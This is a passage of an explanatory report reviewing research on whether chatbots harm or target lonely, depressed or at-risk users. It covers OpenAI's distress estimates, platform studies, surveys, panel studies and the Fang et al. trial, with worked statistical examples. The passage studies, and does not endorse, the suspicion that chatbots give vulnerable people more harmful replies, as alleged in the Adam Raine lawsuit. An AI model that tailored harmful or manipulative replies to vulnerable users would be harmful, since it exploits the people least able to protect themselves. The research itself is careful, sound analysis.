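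If replies are more likely to be harmful later in a conversation, heavy use can look like targeting in another way. The worked example assumed that every reply had the same chance of being harmful. Suppose instead that 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful during the first 20 replies of a conversation and 3 in 1,000 after that. Someone whose conversations last 20 replies then receives 1 harmful reply in 1,000. For someone whose conversations last 100 replies, the rate is (20 × 1 + 80 × 3) ÷ 100 = 2.6 in 1,000.

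Lonely people who have longer conversations would then receive a higher proportion of harmful replies, even if signs of loneliness had no effect on the chatbot's replies. To test for targeting, researchers therefore have to compare replies to similar requests at the same point in conversations of similar length. By OpenAI's own estimate in October 2025, its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, but those models are newer than the one Adam used.

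### Why cases need a denominator

Lawsuits can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they cover only some of the harm that occurred and don't show how often it could have occurred. The Raines say that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they hadn't searched Adam's devices, and other families may never look. Heavy users also leave longer records, which give lawyers more to quote, so the cases that reach court probably overrepresent them.

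More cases won't solve this problem, because they would still leave out the people who told a chatbot about similar troubles and came to no harm. OpenAI says in its *Update on mental health-related work* that a California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT, and that plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides a possible denominator. The company used automated detection to estimate how many people show signs of distress or dependence in a given week. The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports more than 800 million.

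| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 490,000 people, which corresponds to the same 0.07% applied to 700 million users.

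Working out a group's risk from its share of victims requires knowing its share of all users. Suppose half the people whom ChatGPT seriously harmed in some week had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning. People who show such signs make up only 0.15% of users, so their risk would be about 670 times that of everyone else. That ratio would still combine differences in how much each group uses ChatGPT, how often it gives them harmful replies and how susceptible they are to harm from those replies.

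The estimates also don't show how much these people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of messages they send. The share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users with such signs. If those users send an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs, but if they send ten times the average, about one in 70 does.

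Many of the people counted may not be ill. OpenAI compares its detection to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.03% of users have psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, the share OpenAI reports, and about 60% of them would be healthy. The detector can also miss people who are in crisis but use ChatGPT only for recipes or code.

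The estimates describe users rather than replies, which is their most important limitation for the question of targeting. OpenAI says a model update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these sensitive areas, but a 65% reduction could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model was automatically graded 91% compliant, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It published no comparison with replies to users who show no signs of distress. Even a full comparison would depend on who judged the replies, since clinicians agreed on which were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

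### Platform records of heavy ChatGPT users

Phang and colleagues had records that outside researchers usually lack. They studied heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the model aloud. Each day for about three months, they added the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages to the heavy-user group. They compared this group with randomly chosen voice users, and used a language model to look for 25 kinds of emotional cue in the conversations.

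Emotional use was heavily concentrated in a small share of users. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most kinds of emotional cue, most of these people showed it rarely or almost never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Among the tenth who showed a cue most often, it appeared regularly, and for a small number of people it appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over heavy users would therefore describe hardly any of them.

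Unlike most surveys, the study also measured some of the model's behaviour. Six of the cues concerned ChatGPT's messages, such as whether it used pet names, mirrored the user or asked personal questions. The share of conversations in which it used pet names was more than twice as high for heavy users as for the comparison group. Because this is a share, having more conversations would not alone explain the difference. But a pet name isn't necessarily harmful, and the user may have asked for it or used one first.

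The counting method could also exaggerate the connection between a user's emotions and the model's warmth. To save computing, the researchers first screened each conversation for general signs such as loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. They looked for pet names and other specific cues only in conversations that passed the relevant screen, and recorded the cues as absent from the rest. If ChatGPT called someone "honey" while helping with a spreadsheet, the count would probably miss it. Screening this way is reasonable for describing emotional use, but a test of targeting would have to examine replies in emotional and neutral conversations in the same way.

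The study's survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group held these views. The survey took place once, in November 2024, when people were already using voice mode, and its questions were mainly about their view of ChatGPT, so it can't show who was lonely before they started.

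Among heavy users active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell over time for most, though it rose for a small group. This is weak evidence that heavy use doesn't usually make conversations more emotional. But people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some might have been at a temporary peak and would have returned to normal anyway. Everyone in this part of the study was also a heavy user, so the collider bias described above could distort comparisons among them.

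### Motive and disclosure on Character.AI

People's reasons for using a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. The researchers asked about participants' close friends and relatives, their reasons for using the app, how much they revealed to chatbots, and their well-being. They also collected 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of the participants.

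Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to give companionship as their main reason and disclosed more to chatbots. They didn't use chatbots more intensively overall, so self-selection here seems to affect how people use chatbots rather than how much.

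Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with a self-reported score adapted from a scale for Facebook use, not by counting minutes or messages. The score partly reflects how much chatbots are part of someone's routine and how proud they are of using them, so a person who enjoys the app can score higher than someone who uses it for just as long but regrets it. This may partly explain why people with higher scores reported better well-being.

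People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity score, and the gap was larger at higher intensity. The gap grew because heavier use went with better well-being among the other users and with almost no difference among companion users. The published coefficients don't show that companion users feel worse the more they use chatbots. The coefficient for intensity, which is the estimated difference in well-being that goes with a difference in intensity when the other factors in the model are equal, was 0.30 for people with other motives. For companion users it was 0.31 lower, or about −0.01.

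For disclosure, by contrast, the coefficient was 0.08 for people with other motives and 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 for companion users, so companion users who revealed more reported lower well-being. Targeting could produce this pattern, because people who disclose more give the chatbot more cues to their vulnerability. But unhappy people also have more problems to disclose. Conversations with high disclosure often included emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%), which could lower well-being whatever the chatbot wrote.

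The disclosure finding is also fragile because it depends on the 11.8% who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, or about 130 people. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted everyone who described a chatbot in terms of companionship, they found no clear sign that either intensity or disclosure widened the gap. To explain the pattern with intensity, they suggest that relying on chatbots for company could displace human contact and reduce well-being, or that people with low well-being could be more likely to seek company from chatbots and use them intensively.

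The donated chats could have shown how the chatbots behaved, but the researchers mainly classified the chats by subject. For example, 30.7% of sessions included role-play on risky or dark themes. That figure covers what users wrote as well as the chatbots' replies, and it doesn't show whether less happy users got worse replies to similar messages.

### Surveys of the wider population

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Participants recalled how often they used AI, from "never" to "multiple times a day", and completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. About 10% used AI every day. Of these, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of people who used it less often. After adjustment for age, income and other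 background factors, the odds of such symptoms were 1.29 times as high for daily users.

People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the 27-point questionnaire than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference between these two groups, but they don't show symptoms rising with use at the top of the range. The top category is also very broad, since it would include both a person who asks a chatbot for two recipes a day and someone who talks to one for 3.7 hours a day, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

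Personal use was clearly associated with more symptoms, but work and school use were not. This suggests that the purpose of use matters, or that people with different purposes differ to begin with. Adjusting for social media use hardly changed the results, so general time online probably doesn't explain them. But Perlis and colleagues couldn't rule out earlier psychiatric diagnoses as a confounder. They say their findings are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms and with depressive symptoms causing AI use.

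*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use of generative AI and depressive symptoms. Using it for chatting or companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), but so was using it for programming or debugging (0.057) and for help with writing (0.060). The association with programming seems unlikely to come from chatbots exploiting lonely students. More likely, students who need this help are under more pressure. Since ordinary differences between students can produce associations of this size, the similar one for companionship is little evidence of how chatbots treat lonely people.

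*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) gives a clearer example of vulnerable people using chatbots more. Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those with possible early symptoms of psychosis. People with higher scores were no more likely to have ever used generative AI. Among people who had used it, 22.0% of the higher-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the lower-risk group. The higher-risk group was also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day (18.0% against 9.5%), but not clearly more likely to have sessions of over half an hour.

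The higher-risk group probably had greater exposure because it used chatbots more often. It also reported relying on them more for emotional support and was more likely to see them as friends or therapists, so its members may have different conversations as well as more of them. The share reporting each delusion-related experience with AI ranged from 13.3% to 30.7%. Some items asked about beliefs, such as paranoid thoughts about AI, which a person could hold without having received a harmful reply.

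None of these studies measured vulnerability before people started using chatbots:

| Study | How it measured use | How it measured vulnerability or distress | What it recorded of the chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, platform records and survey | Logged voice messages | Emotional cues in conversations and a survey about attitudes to ChatGPT | Pet names, mirroring and similar cues, but not harm |
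| Zhang and colleagues | Self-reported intensity score | Network size and well-being, in the same survey as use | Subjects of donated chats, but not harmful replies |
| Perlis and colleagues | Recalled frequency | Depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks | Nothing |
| Buck and Maheux | Recalled frequency and number of conversations | Possible early symptoms of psychosis, in the same survey as use | Users' own accounts of delusion-related experiences |

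When surveys ask people to recall their chatbot use, depressed people may remember it differently from others or be more willing to admit to it. This could create an association between depression and chatbot use even if both groups used chatbots equally. Platform logs avoid this problem, but they usually cover only one company's product and contain little about the user's life outside it.

### Three explanations for one gradient

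Lonelier people may turn to chatbots more, so a steady increase in loneliness with chatbot use isn't enough to show that chatbots cause loneliness.

In an invented survey of 1,000 users, 20% of light users, 30% of moderate users and 40% of heavy users are lonely. The last three columns of the table show how many users were lonely before they started, under three explanations.

| Use | Users | Lonely at the survey | Already lonely, if only self-selection | Already lonely, if only harm from use | Already lonely, if both |
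|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 600 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Moderate | 300 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Heavy | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

If self-selection is the only cause, the chatbot makes nobody lonely, but lonely people are twice as likely as others to become heavy users (16% against 8%). If harm from use is the only cause, 20% of every group was lonely at the start, and the chatbot later made 30 moderate users and 20 heavy users lonely. If both are causes, lonely people use the chatbot somewhat more, and it also makes 25 people lonely. The survey results are the same in all three cases, with 120, 90 and 40 lonely people.

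Asking people about loneliness before their first chatbot conversation would help separate these explanations, but it wouldn't show whether any of the harm came from targeting.

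## Studies that follow the same people over time

To see whether loneliness comes before or after heavy chatbot use, researchers can run a *panel study*, in which they ask the same people the same questions several times. Each round is called a *wave*. If people who are lonely at one wave use chatbots more by the next, self-selection is a likely reason. If heavy users at one wave are lonelier by the next, chatbot use may be harming them.

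### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers often analyse such data with a *cross-lagged panel model*. With two waves, its core is a pair of equations:

*loneliness at wave 2 = a × loneliness at wave 1 + b × use at wave 1 + remainder*

*use at wave 2 = c × use at wave 1 + d × loneliness at wave 1 + remainder*

The coefficients a and c account for people's tendency to stay as they were. Someone who is lonely in January will probably still be lonely in May. The cross-lagged coefficient b measures how later loneliness differs between people who were equally lonely at wave 1 but used chatbots different amounts. The other cross-lagged coefficient, d, measures how later chatbot use differs between people who used chatbots equally at wave 1 but were not equally lonely. Researchers usually standardize both, so b = 0.10 means that one standard deviation more use is associated with 0.1 standard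 deviations more loneliness later.

This works badly if people differ in lasting ways that one questionnaire doesn't fully capture. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 are lonely by temperament and 500 are not. On any given day, 80% of the lonely half and 20% of the others report feeling lonely in a survey. 60% of the lonely half and 20% of the others are heavy chatbot users. The chatbot has no effect on anyone.

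Now consider only the 500 people who say at wave 1 that they don't feel lonely:

| Chatbot use | People not lonely at wave 1 | Of these, lonely at wave 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 140 | 64 | 46% |
| Light | 360 | 96 | 27% |

Of the 140 heavy users, 60 were lonely by temperament but happened to answer the first survey on a good day, compared with 40 of the 360 light users. Adjusting for the first answer did not remove this lasting difference between the groups, which makes heavy use appear to cause loneliness.

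A *random-intercept* cross-lagged model tries to remove it by splitting each answer into three parts:

*loneliness at a wave = average for that wave + the person's standing difference from the average + their departure from their own usual level*

The model splits use in the same way, and its cross-lagged coefficients connect only the departures from each person's usual level. It tests whether people who use a chatbot more than is usual for them later become lonelier than is usual for them. In the invented example nobody's use changes, so there would be no departures in use to connect to later loneliness. The method needs at least three waves of data, because two are too few to distinguish a person's usual level from a departure.

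*Beyond access* examined internet use among older Chinese adults. People who persistently used the internet in fewer ways also had persistently more depressive symptoms. But after the researchers separated out these lasting differences between people, a change in someone's internet use didn't predict a later change in their symptoms (coefficient −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

The separation can also hide harm. If years of chatbot use had made someone lonely before the first wave, and neither their use nor their loneliness changed afterwards, the model would count the harm as a stable difference between people and exclude it from the estimated effect of chatbot use.

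### A third event between waves

Suppose a study surveys people in January, May and September, and one woman's partner leaves her in April. She starts talking to a chatbot within days, so her use is up by the May survey. Her isolation builds more slowly, as friends she shared with her partner stop calling, and it doesn't show until September. In the data, her chatbot use rises before her isolation does, although the breakup caused both. Random intercepts don't correct for this, because they remove only differences between people that stay the same throughout the study.

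Researchers can ask about such events and add them to the model, but this only works for things they thought to measure. *Reciprocal Within-Person Dynamics Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Physical Activity, and Loneliness*, a three-wave study of Chinese adolescents, used sex, age and family circumstances to explain lasting differences between gamers, and weekly gaming time to explain departures from a gamer's usual level.

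The time between surveys also matters, because a survey four months later may not detect that a chatbot lifted someone's mood for an evening or lowered it for a week.

### Loneliness and social chatbot use in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40.

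At each wave, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. This covered advice on life decisions, regular conversation and companionship. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use at each wave, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. A single question asked how emotionally isolated people had felt, and a broader measure assessed their social connection. The results differ:

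| | Emotional isolation (single question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Does feeling more isolated or less connected predict more social use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Does more social use predict feeling more isolated or less connected later? | Yes | No significant link |

The abstract links loneliness to later use only on the measure of social connection, but Hedrih and Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* report the same link for emotional isolation. There is therefore evidence of self-selection on both measures, but evidence that social use does harm on only one.

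Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it, whereas feelings of isolation can shift more easily. That's plausible, but the invented example suggests another possibility. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so adjusting for the earlier answer may not fully account for a person's standing isolation, and chatbot use could then act as a proxy for the rest. A broader, steadier measure would reduce this problem. Random intercepts would deal with much of it, and four waves are enough to estimate them. According to the abstract, *increased* use predicts *increased* loneliness, which is a claim about change, but if the estimates also reflect standing differences, the harm from use could be smaller than it looks.

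The study gives some evidence against the idea that a breakup leads people to use chatbots more. Participants reported major life events, such as moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. Those who had been through a major event didn't go on to use chatbots more. This was also true of people who had been through a breakup, even though they felt less socially connected four months later. But a list of events is likely to miss slower changes, such as friends growing less close.

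Only 979 participants, or 46%, completed all four surveys. If people whose isolation was getting worse were more likely to stop answering, and chatbot use affected who stopped, the estimates could be too high or too low. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns without committing to one test in advance, which makes chance findings more likely.

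The study also provides little evidence about severely lonely people, for whom targeting would matter most. The Association for Psychological Science reports that researchers don't yet know whether chatbots help or harm them. At any given wave, most participants didn't use chatbots socially.

### Adolescents and AI dependence

An earlier panel study found evidence of self-selection but no evidence of harm. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed Chinese schoolchildren in the spring and autumn terms of 2022 and analysed answers from the 3,843 who took part in both waves, whose average age was 13. Students completed standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety, along with five questions about dependence on AI that the researchers had adapted from smartphone addiction scales.

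| Predictor in spring | Outcome in autumn | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

Students who were more depressed or anxious became slightly more dependent on AI than classmates who had started out equally dependent. For the reverse path, from dependence to depression, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.045. The study found no evidence of harm, and if its model is right, a large average effect over those months is unlikely.

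Huang and colleagues also asked why students used AI. Depressed and anxious students became more inclined to use it to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and students with these motives became more dependent on it. But the indirect effects of depression and anxiety on dependence through these motives were tiny, at 0.005 to 0.009. Using AI for entertainment or information didn't predict later dependence. These results fit the survey of Character.AI users, in which people with fewer close contacts used chatbots for different reasons but not more intensively.

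These results may not apply directly to today's chatbots. The paper's definition of AI includes social robots, ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Siri, but the first wave took place months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most students were probably thinking of voice assistants, which could hardly hold the kind of conversation that appears in the lawsuits. With only two waves, the researchers also couldn't separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students. One dependence question is whether students feel anxious and upset when they can't use AI, and an anxious child may be more likely to agree however much they use it.

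Dependence on AI also differs from how much someone uses it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a later three-wave study, points out that frequent use may just reflect productive study, while dependence on reassurance from AI may reflect insecurity. A student could score high on dependence but send few messages, and so have little exposure to harmful replies.

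Later panel studies haven't settled the question. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed somewhat older students over three waves and measured how much support they felt they got from chatbots. Students who felt one standard deviation more support at the second wave scored about 0.9 points lower on an eight-question loneliness scale at the third. But students who felt more support also became more socially anxious (a coefficient of about 0.16), and socially anxious students became lonelier (about 0.2).

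One route links chatbot support to more loneliness and the other to less, so a study that measured only the overall link would miss the route through anxiety. The researchers describe all of these links as predictive associations rather than effects. Feeling supported also depends partly on how a student judges the replies, so two students who received identical replies could report different levels of support.

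### Replika users before and after their first post

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided the recall problem of surveys by studying what people wrote on Reddit. They identified 3,451 people who used phrases such as "my Replika" in the main Replika forum. They then collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

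The researchers did the same for three comparison groups. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and another posted about voice assistants. The third posted in general forums about films or cute animals and not about AI assistants. These people had no adoption date, so the researchers gave each of them an arbitrary one, drawn so that the dates were spread similarly to those of Replika users.

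#### How the matching worked

Replika users probably differed from other Reddit users from the start, so a plain comparison would confuse self-selection with the effect of the app. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by *matching*, which means comparing people who looked alike beforehand:

1. They described each person's earlier posts: how often the person posted, which words they used, and how many posts showed signs of depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts, loneliness or grief.
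2. From these descriptions they estimated a *propensity score*, the chance that someone with such a history would belong to the Replika group.
3. They sorted people into 100 bands by score and dropped any band with fewer than five people from either group.
4. They compared Replika users with other people in the same band.

People in the same band had about the same estimated chance of becoming Replika posters, so those who didn't become posters give a rough idea of what would have happened to the others without Replika. Seventy bands remained, with 1,984 Replika users. The largest difference between the groups on any measured characteristic fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under the researchers' limit of 0.25. The people excluded from the analysis probably include the Replika users least like anyone else on Reddit, who may also have been among the most isolated.

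The researchers then used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

*estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among matched comparison users*

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced all Reddit users equally, and comparing changes rather than levels removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody adopted Replika.

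#### What changed

Signs of distress increased more in Replika users' posts than in posts from any of the comparison groups. The share of posts classified as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more. The difference was 0.61 to 1.39 points for signs of suicidal thoughts and 1.28 to 1.83 points for depression. Yuan and colleagues also give the difference in loneliness in relative terms, as 63% to 106%. That sounds much larger, presumably because few posts are about loneliness.

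But Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers count as a possible sign of better well-being. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, some said that chatbots had helped them rehearse difficult conversations or become more confident.

The figures weaken the finding on loneliness. The average change listed for Replika users is only 0.03, while the changes for the comparison groups range from −0.30 to −0.47. If these are changes from the year before to the year after, as they appear to be, Replika users hardly became lonelier, and the gap arose mainly because the comparison users' posts became less lonely. The corresponding figure for suicidal thoughts rose by 0.12 among Replika users and fell by 0.10 to 0.19 among the others.

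The matching could have caused such a fall. Suppose 2% of Replika users' posts are normally about loneliness, compared with 1% for everyone else. To find good matches, a researcher has to pick comparison users who were unusually lonely that year, with 2% of their posts about it. The next year, those users drift back toward 1%, while the Replika users stay at 2%. Replika then seems to have prevented a recovery, although it had no effect. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups' trends looked similar in the year before adoption, but they also used that year for matching, so the check might not reveal the problem.

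#### What matching cannot remove

Matching on Reddit posts can miss confounders that people didn't write about there, such as a bereavement. One interviewee had set up a chatbot character to resemble the partner he had lost. If he had never mentioned her death on Reddit, the researchers would have matched him with people who hadn't lost anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out concurrent life events or changes offline.

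The adoption date is also approximate, because it is the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum, not of their first conversation with Replika. Someone might use the app happily for a year and join the forum only when something goes wrong, while someone else might join before trying it. One post paraphrased in the study came from someone who was losing friends, struggling with loneliness and wanted to know whether Replika could help. Under the study's rule, that post could mark adoption, and a classifier would probably count it as a sign of loneliness, even though the loneliness came before any use.

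By definition, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their adoption date. So unless the researchers excluded posts in those forums, they compared a year without posts about an AI companion with a year that included them. People may write about loneliness more readily in a forum where others do the same, even if they are no lonelier than before.

Events that affect only Replika users are another problem. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that after a 2023 update to the app, many users described their companions as "lobotomized". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that the share of posts about mental health in the Replika forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update, or from 4 posts to 63. Yuan and colleagues identified Replika users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, so some of them may have joined the forum because the update upset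 them. Comparing them with people who posted about ChatGPT or films can't correct for this, because the update didn't affect those people.

Any distress from the update would be harm caused by the product, but not an effect of starting to use Replika. The update also wouldn't count as targeting vulnerable users, because Luka changed the app for its users generally.

### Self-selection and the missing replies

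The evidence for self-selection is stronger than the evidence for harm. In both the four-country panel and the Chinese school panel, lonely or distressed people later used chatbots more, or depended on them more, despite large differences in age, country and technology. There is evidence that use leads to distress on one of Folk and Dunn's two measures, but not in the school panel. The Reddit data also provide some, but with the problems just described.

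The small coefficients probably understate how much self-selection there is. A cross-lagged path from loneliness to use captures only changes in use between surveys. If lonely people took up chatbots before the first survey and kept using them at a steady rate, this would appear as a correlation in the first survey, and the path could be close to zero. To estimate how much self-selection adds to vulnerable users' exposure, researchers would need to know the total difference in use between vulnerable people and others, preferably in number of messages.

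None of these studies recorded the chatbots' replies, so none could observe targeting. Even if future panels confirm that social use makes people more isolated, that would not show targeting. A chatbot that treats everyone the same could have this effect if talking to it takes the place of seeing friends. One person whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed said that Replika was enough and that they no longer saw much need for a social circle. That account doesn't describe a harmful reply, or any difference between how Replika responded to this person and how it would respond to a happier user.

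Finding no average harm wouldn't rule out targeting either. If AI had raised depression by one standard deviation in 1% of the students Huang and colleagues surveyed, the average for all students would have risen by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for a study of that size to detect.

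## Randomised trials of chatbot use and abstention

Randomised trials avoid the self-selection that affects surveys and panel studies, but only for what the researchers assign. In chatbot trials, researchers have assigned people to text or voice, to warm or cold models, to a chatbot or word games, and to two weeks without AI. None assigned people to hours of daily use, which would be hard to justify if the researchers suspected it was harmful.

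### Two accounts of one trial

Fang and colleagues tested nine conditions, combining three modes of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three types of conversation. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the four-week trial, 981 finished, so the groups may no longer have been alike. For example, if some people quit because the engaging voice irritated them, those left in that group would like it more, on average, than everyone first assigned to it.

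According to the March 2025 abstract, voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot, especially with the neutral voice. The abstract also reports that having personal conversations was associated with slightly more loneliness than having open-ended ones. In OpenAI's account of the same trial, Phang and colleagues also associate voice with better emotional well-being, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot.

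Fang and colleagues dropped these claims from the revised abstract. There they report no significant effects on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, and emphasise that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The title on the MIT Media Lab's website also omits the word "randomized", although the researchers did assign the conditions at random.

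The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The March paper already included a mixed model, a type of regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and that model showed no significant effects of the conditions. The apparent advantage of voice came from comparisons that adjusted for minutes of use.

Adjusting for minutes of use was risky because the assigned mode may have affected how long people used the chatbot. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will look better than it is.

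### Minutes that people chose

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so someone who had a bad month may have talked to it for longer and ended the month lonelier. The researchers measured loneliness at the start and could adjust for it, but that doesn't account for what happened to people during the four weeks.

The link between minutes of use and loneliness is also weaker than the revised abstract suggests. It was no longer statistically significant when Fang and colleagues adjusted for a wider set of characteristics in the March paper. Some of the paper's other results may be less certain than they look. One set of standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another, is about 0.014. That is roughly what 4,905 different people would give, but the trial had only 981, a fifth as many. A person who is lonely one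 week will probably be lonely the next, so five answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of five people. If the analysis treated each person's five answers as independent, the correct standard errors could be up to about 0.032.

### How much the null result rules out

A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the trial was too small to find it. If minutes of use cause loneliness at the rate estimated in the March paper, people with the engaging voice should have ended up slightly lonelier than people with text, because they used the chatbot for 1.81 minutes more a day.

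How much lonelier depends on the unit of the dose coefficient, which is 0.034. It would be easy to read this as 0.034 points of loneliness per extra minute. But the researchers had standardised the minutes, so it means 0.034 points per *standard deviation* of daily use, a measure of how widely people's use varied. Average daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes, with most people near the bottom, so a standard deviation of about 3 minutes is plausible. In that case:

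*implied difference in loneliness = (1.81 ÷ 3) × 0.034 ≈ 0.02 points*

The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4. The implied difference would be about 0.03 points if the standard deviation were 2 minutes, and about 0.01 points if it were 5 minutes.

The trial had little chance of detecting a difference this small. The standard errors for the conditions were about 0.03, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 points on either side of an estimate. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 0.084 points here, or four times the implied difference.

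| Reading of the coefficient | Implied difference between engaging voice and text | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 points per minute (wrong) | 0.06 points | 54% |
| 0.034 points per standard deviation of about 3 minutes | 0.02 points | 10% |

If there were no effect, chance would still produce a significant result 5% of the time, so 10% power is hardly better. Raising the power to 80% would take about 17 times as many people, or around 17,000.

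We would expect a null result from this trial whether or not longer use causes loneliness. A reader who gets the unit wrong would think the trial had a reasonable chance of showing that it does, and would therefore mistake the null result for some evidence that self-selection explains the link.

The result rules out large differences between the modes. If an estimate is close to zero, its confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.06 points, or 2% of the scale's range. So replacing text with an engaging voice probably doesn't make the average person much lonelier over four weeks of use at about five minutes a day.

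By the same arithmetic, if the text and engaging-voice groups ended up equally lonely, adjusting for minutes would still make the engaging-voice group look about 0.02 points less lonely. The adjustment subtracts the model's estimate of the loneliness associated with that group's 1.81 extra minutes.

### Why assigned voice is a poor instrument

Chance did affect how many minutes people used ChatGPT, because it decided who got the engaging voice. Researchers sometimes exploit this kind of accident by using the assignment as an *instrument*, something that changes the supposed cause at random. The simplest version is a division:

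*effect per minute = difference in loneliness between groups ÷ difference in minutes between groups*

This division works only if the voice affects loneliness solely through minutes of use. That's very unlikely, because hearing an engaging voice differs from reading text even when both last five minutes. Fang and colleagues also report that both the chatbot's and the participants' behaviour differed across conditions. Suppose the voice comforts people enough to lower their loneliness by 0.02 points, while the extra minutes raise it by 0.02. The groups would end up equally lonely, so the division would give an effect of zero for the extra minutes even though they increased loneliness.

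An extra minute of voice may also add fewer replies than an extra minute of typing, and people with the engaging voice could have received fewer replies in total than people with text. We could then learn little about exposure from an instrument for minutes.

The estimate would be very imprecise even without these problems. Dividing the standard error of 0.03 by 1.81 gives about 0.017 points per minute, so the confidence interval extends about 0.032 points either side of the estimate. If the standard deviation is 3 minutes, the March coefficient is equivalent to about 0.011 points per minute. The interval extends about three times that far on each side, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

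### Assigning how warm the model is

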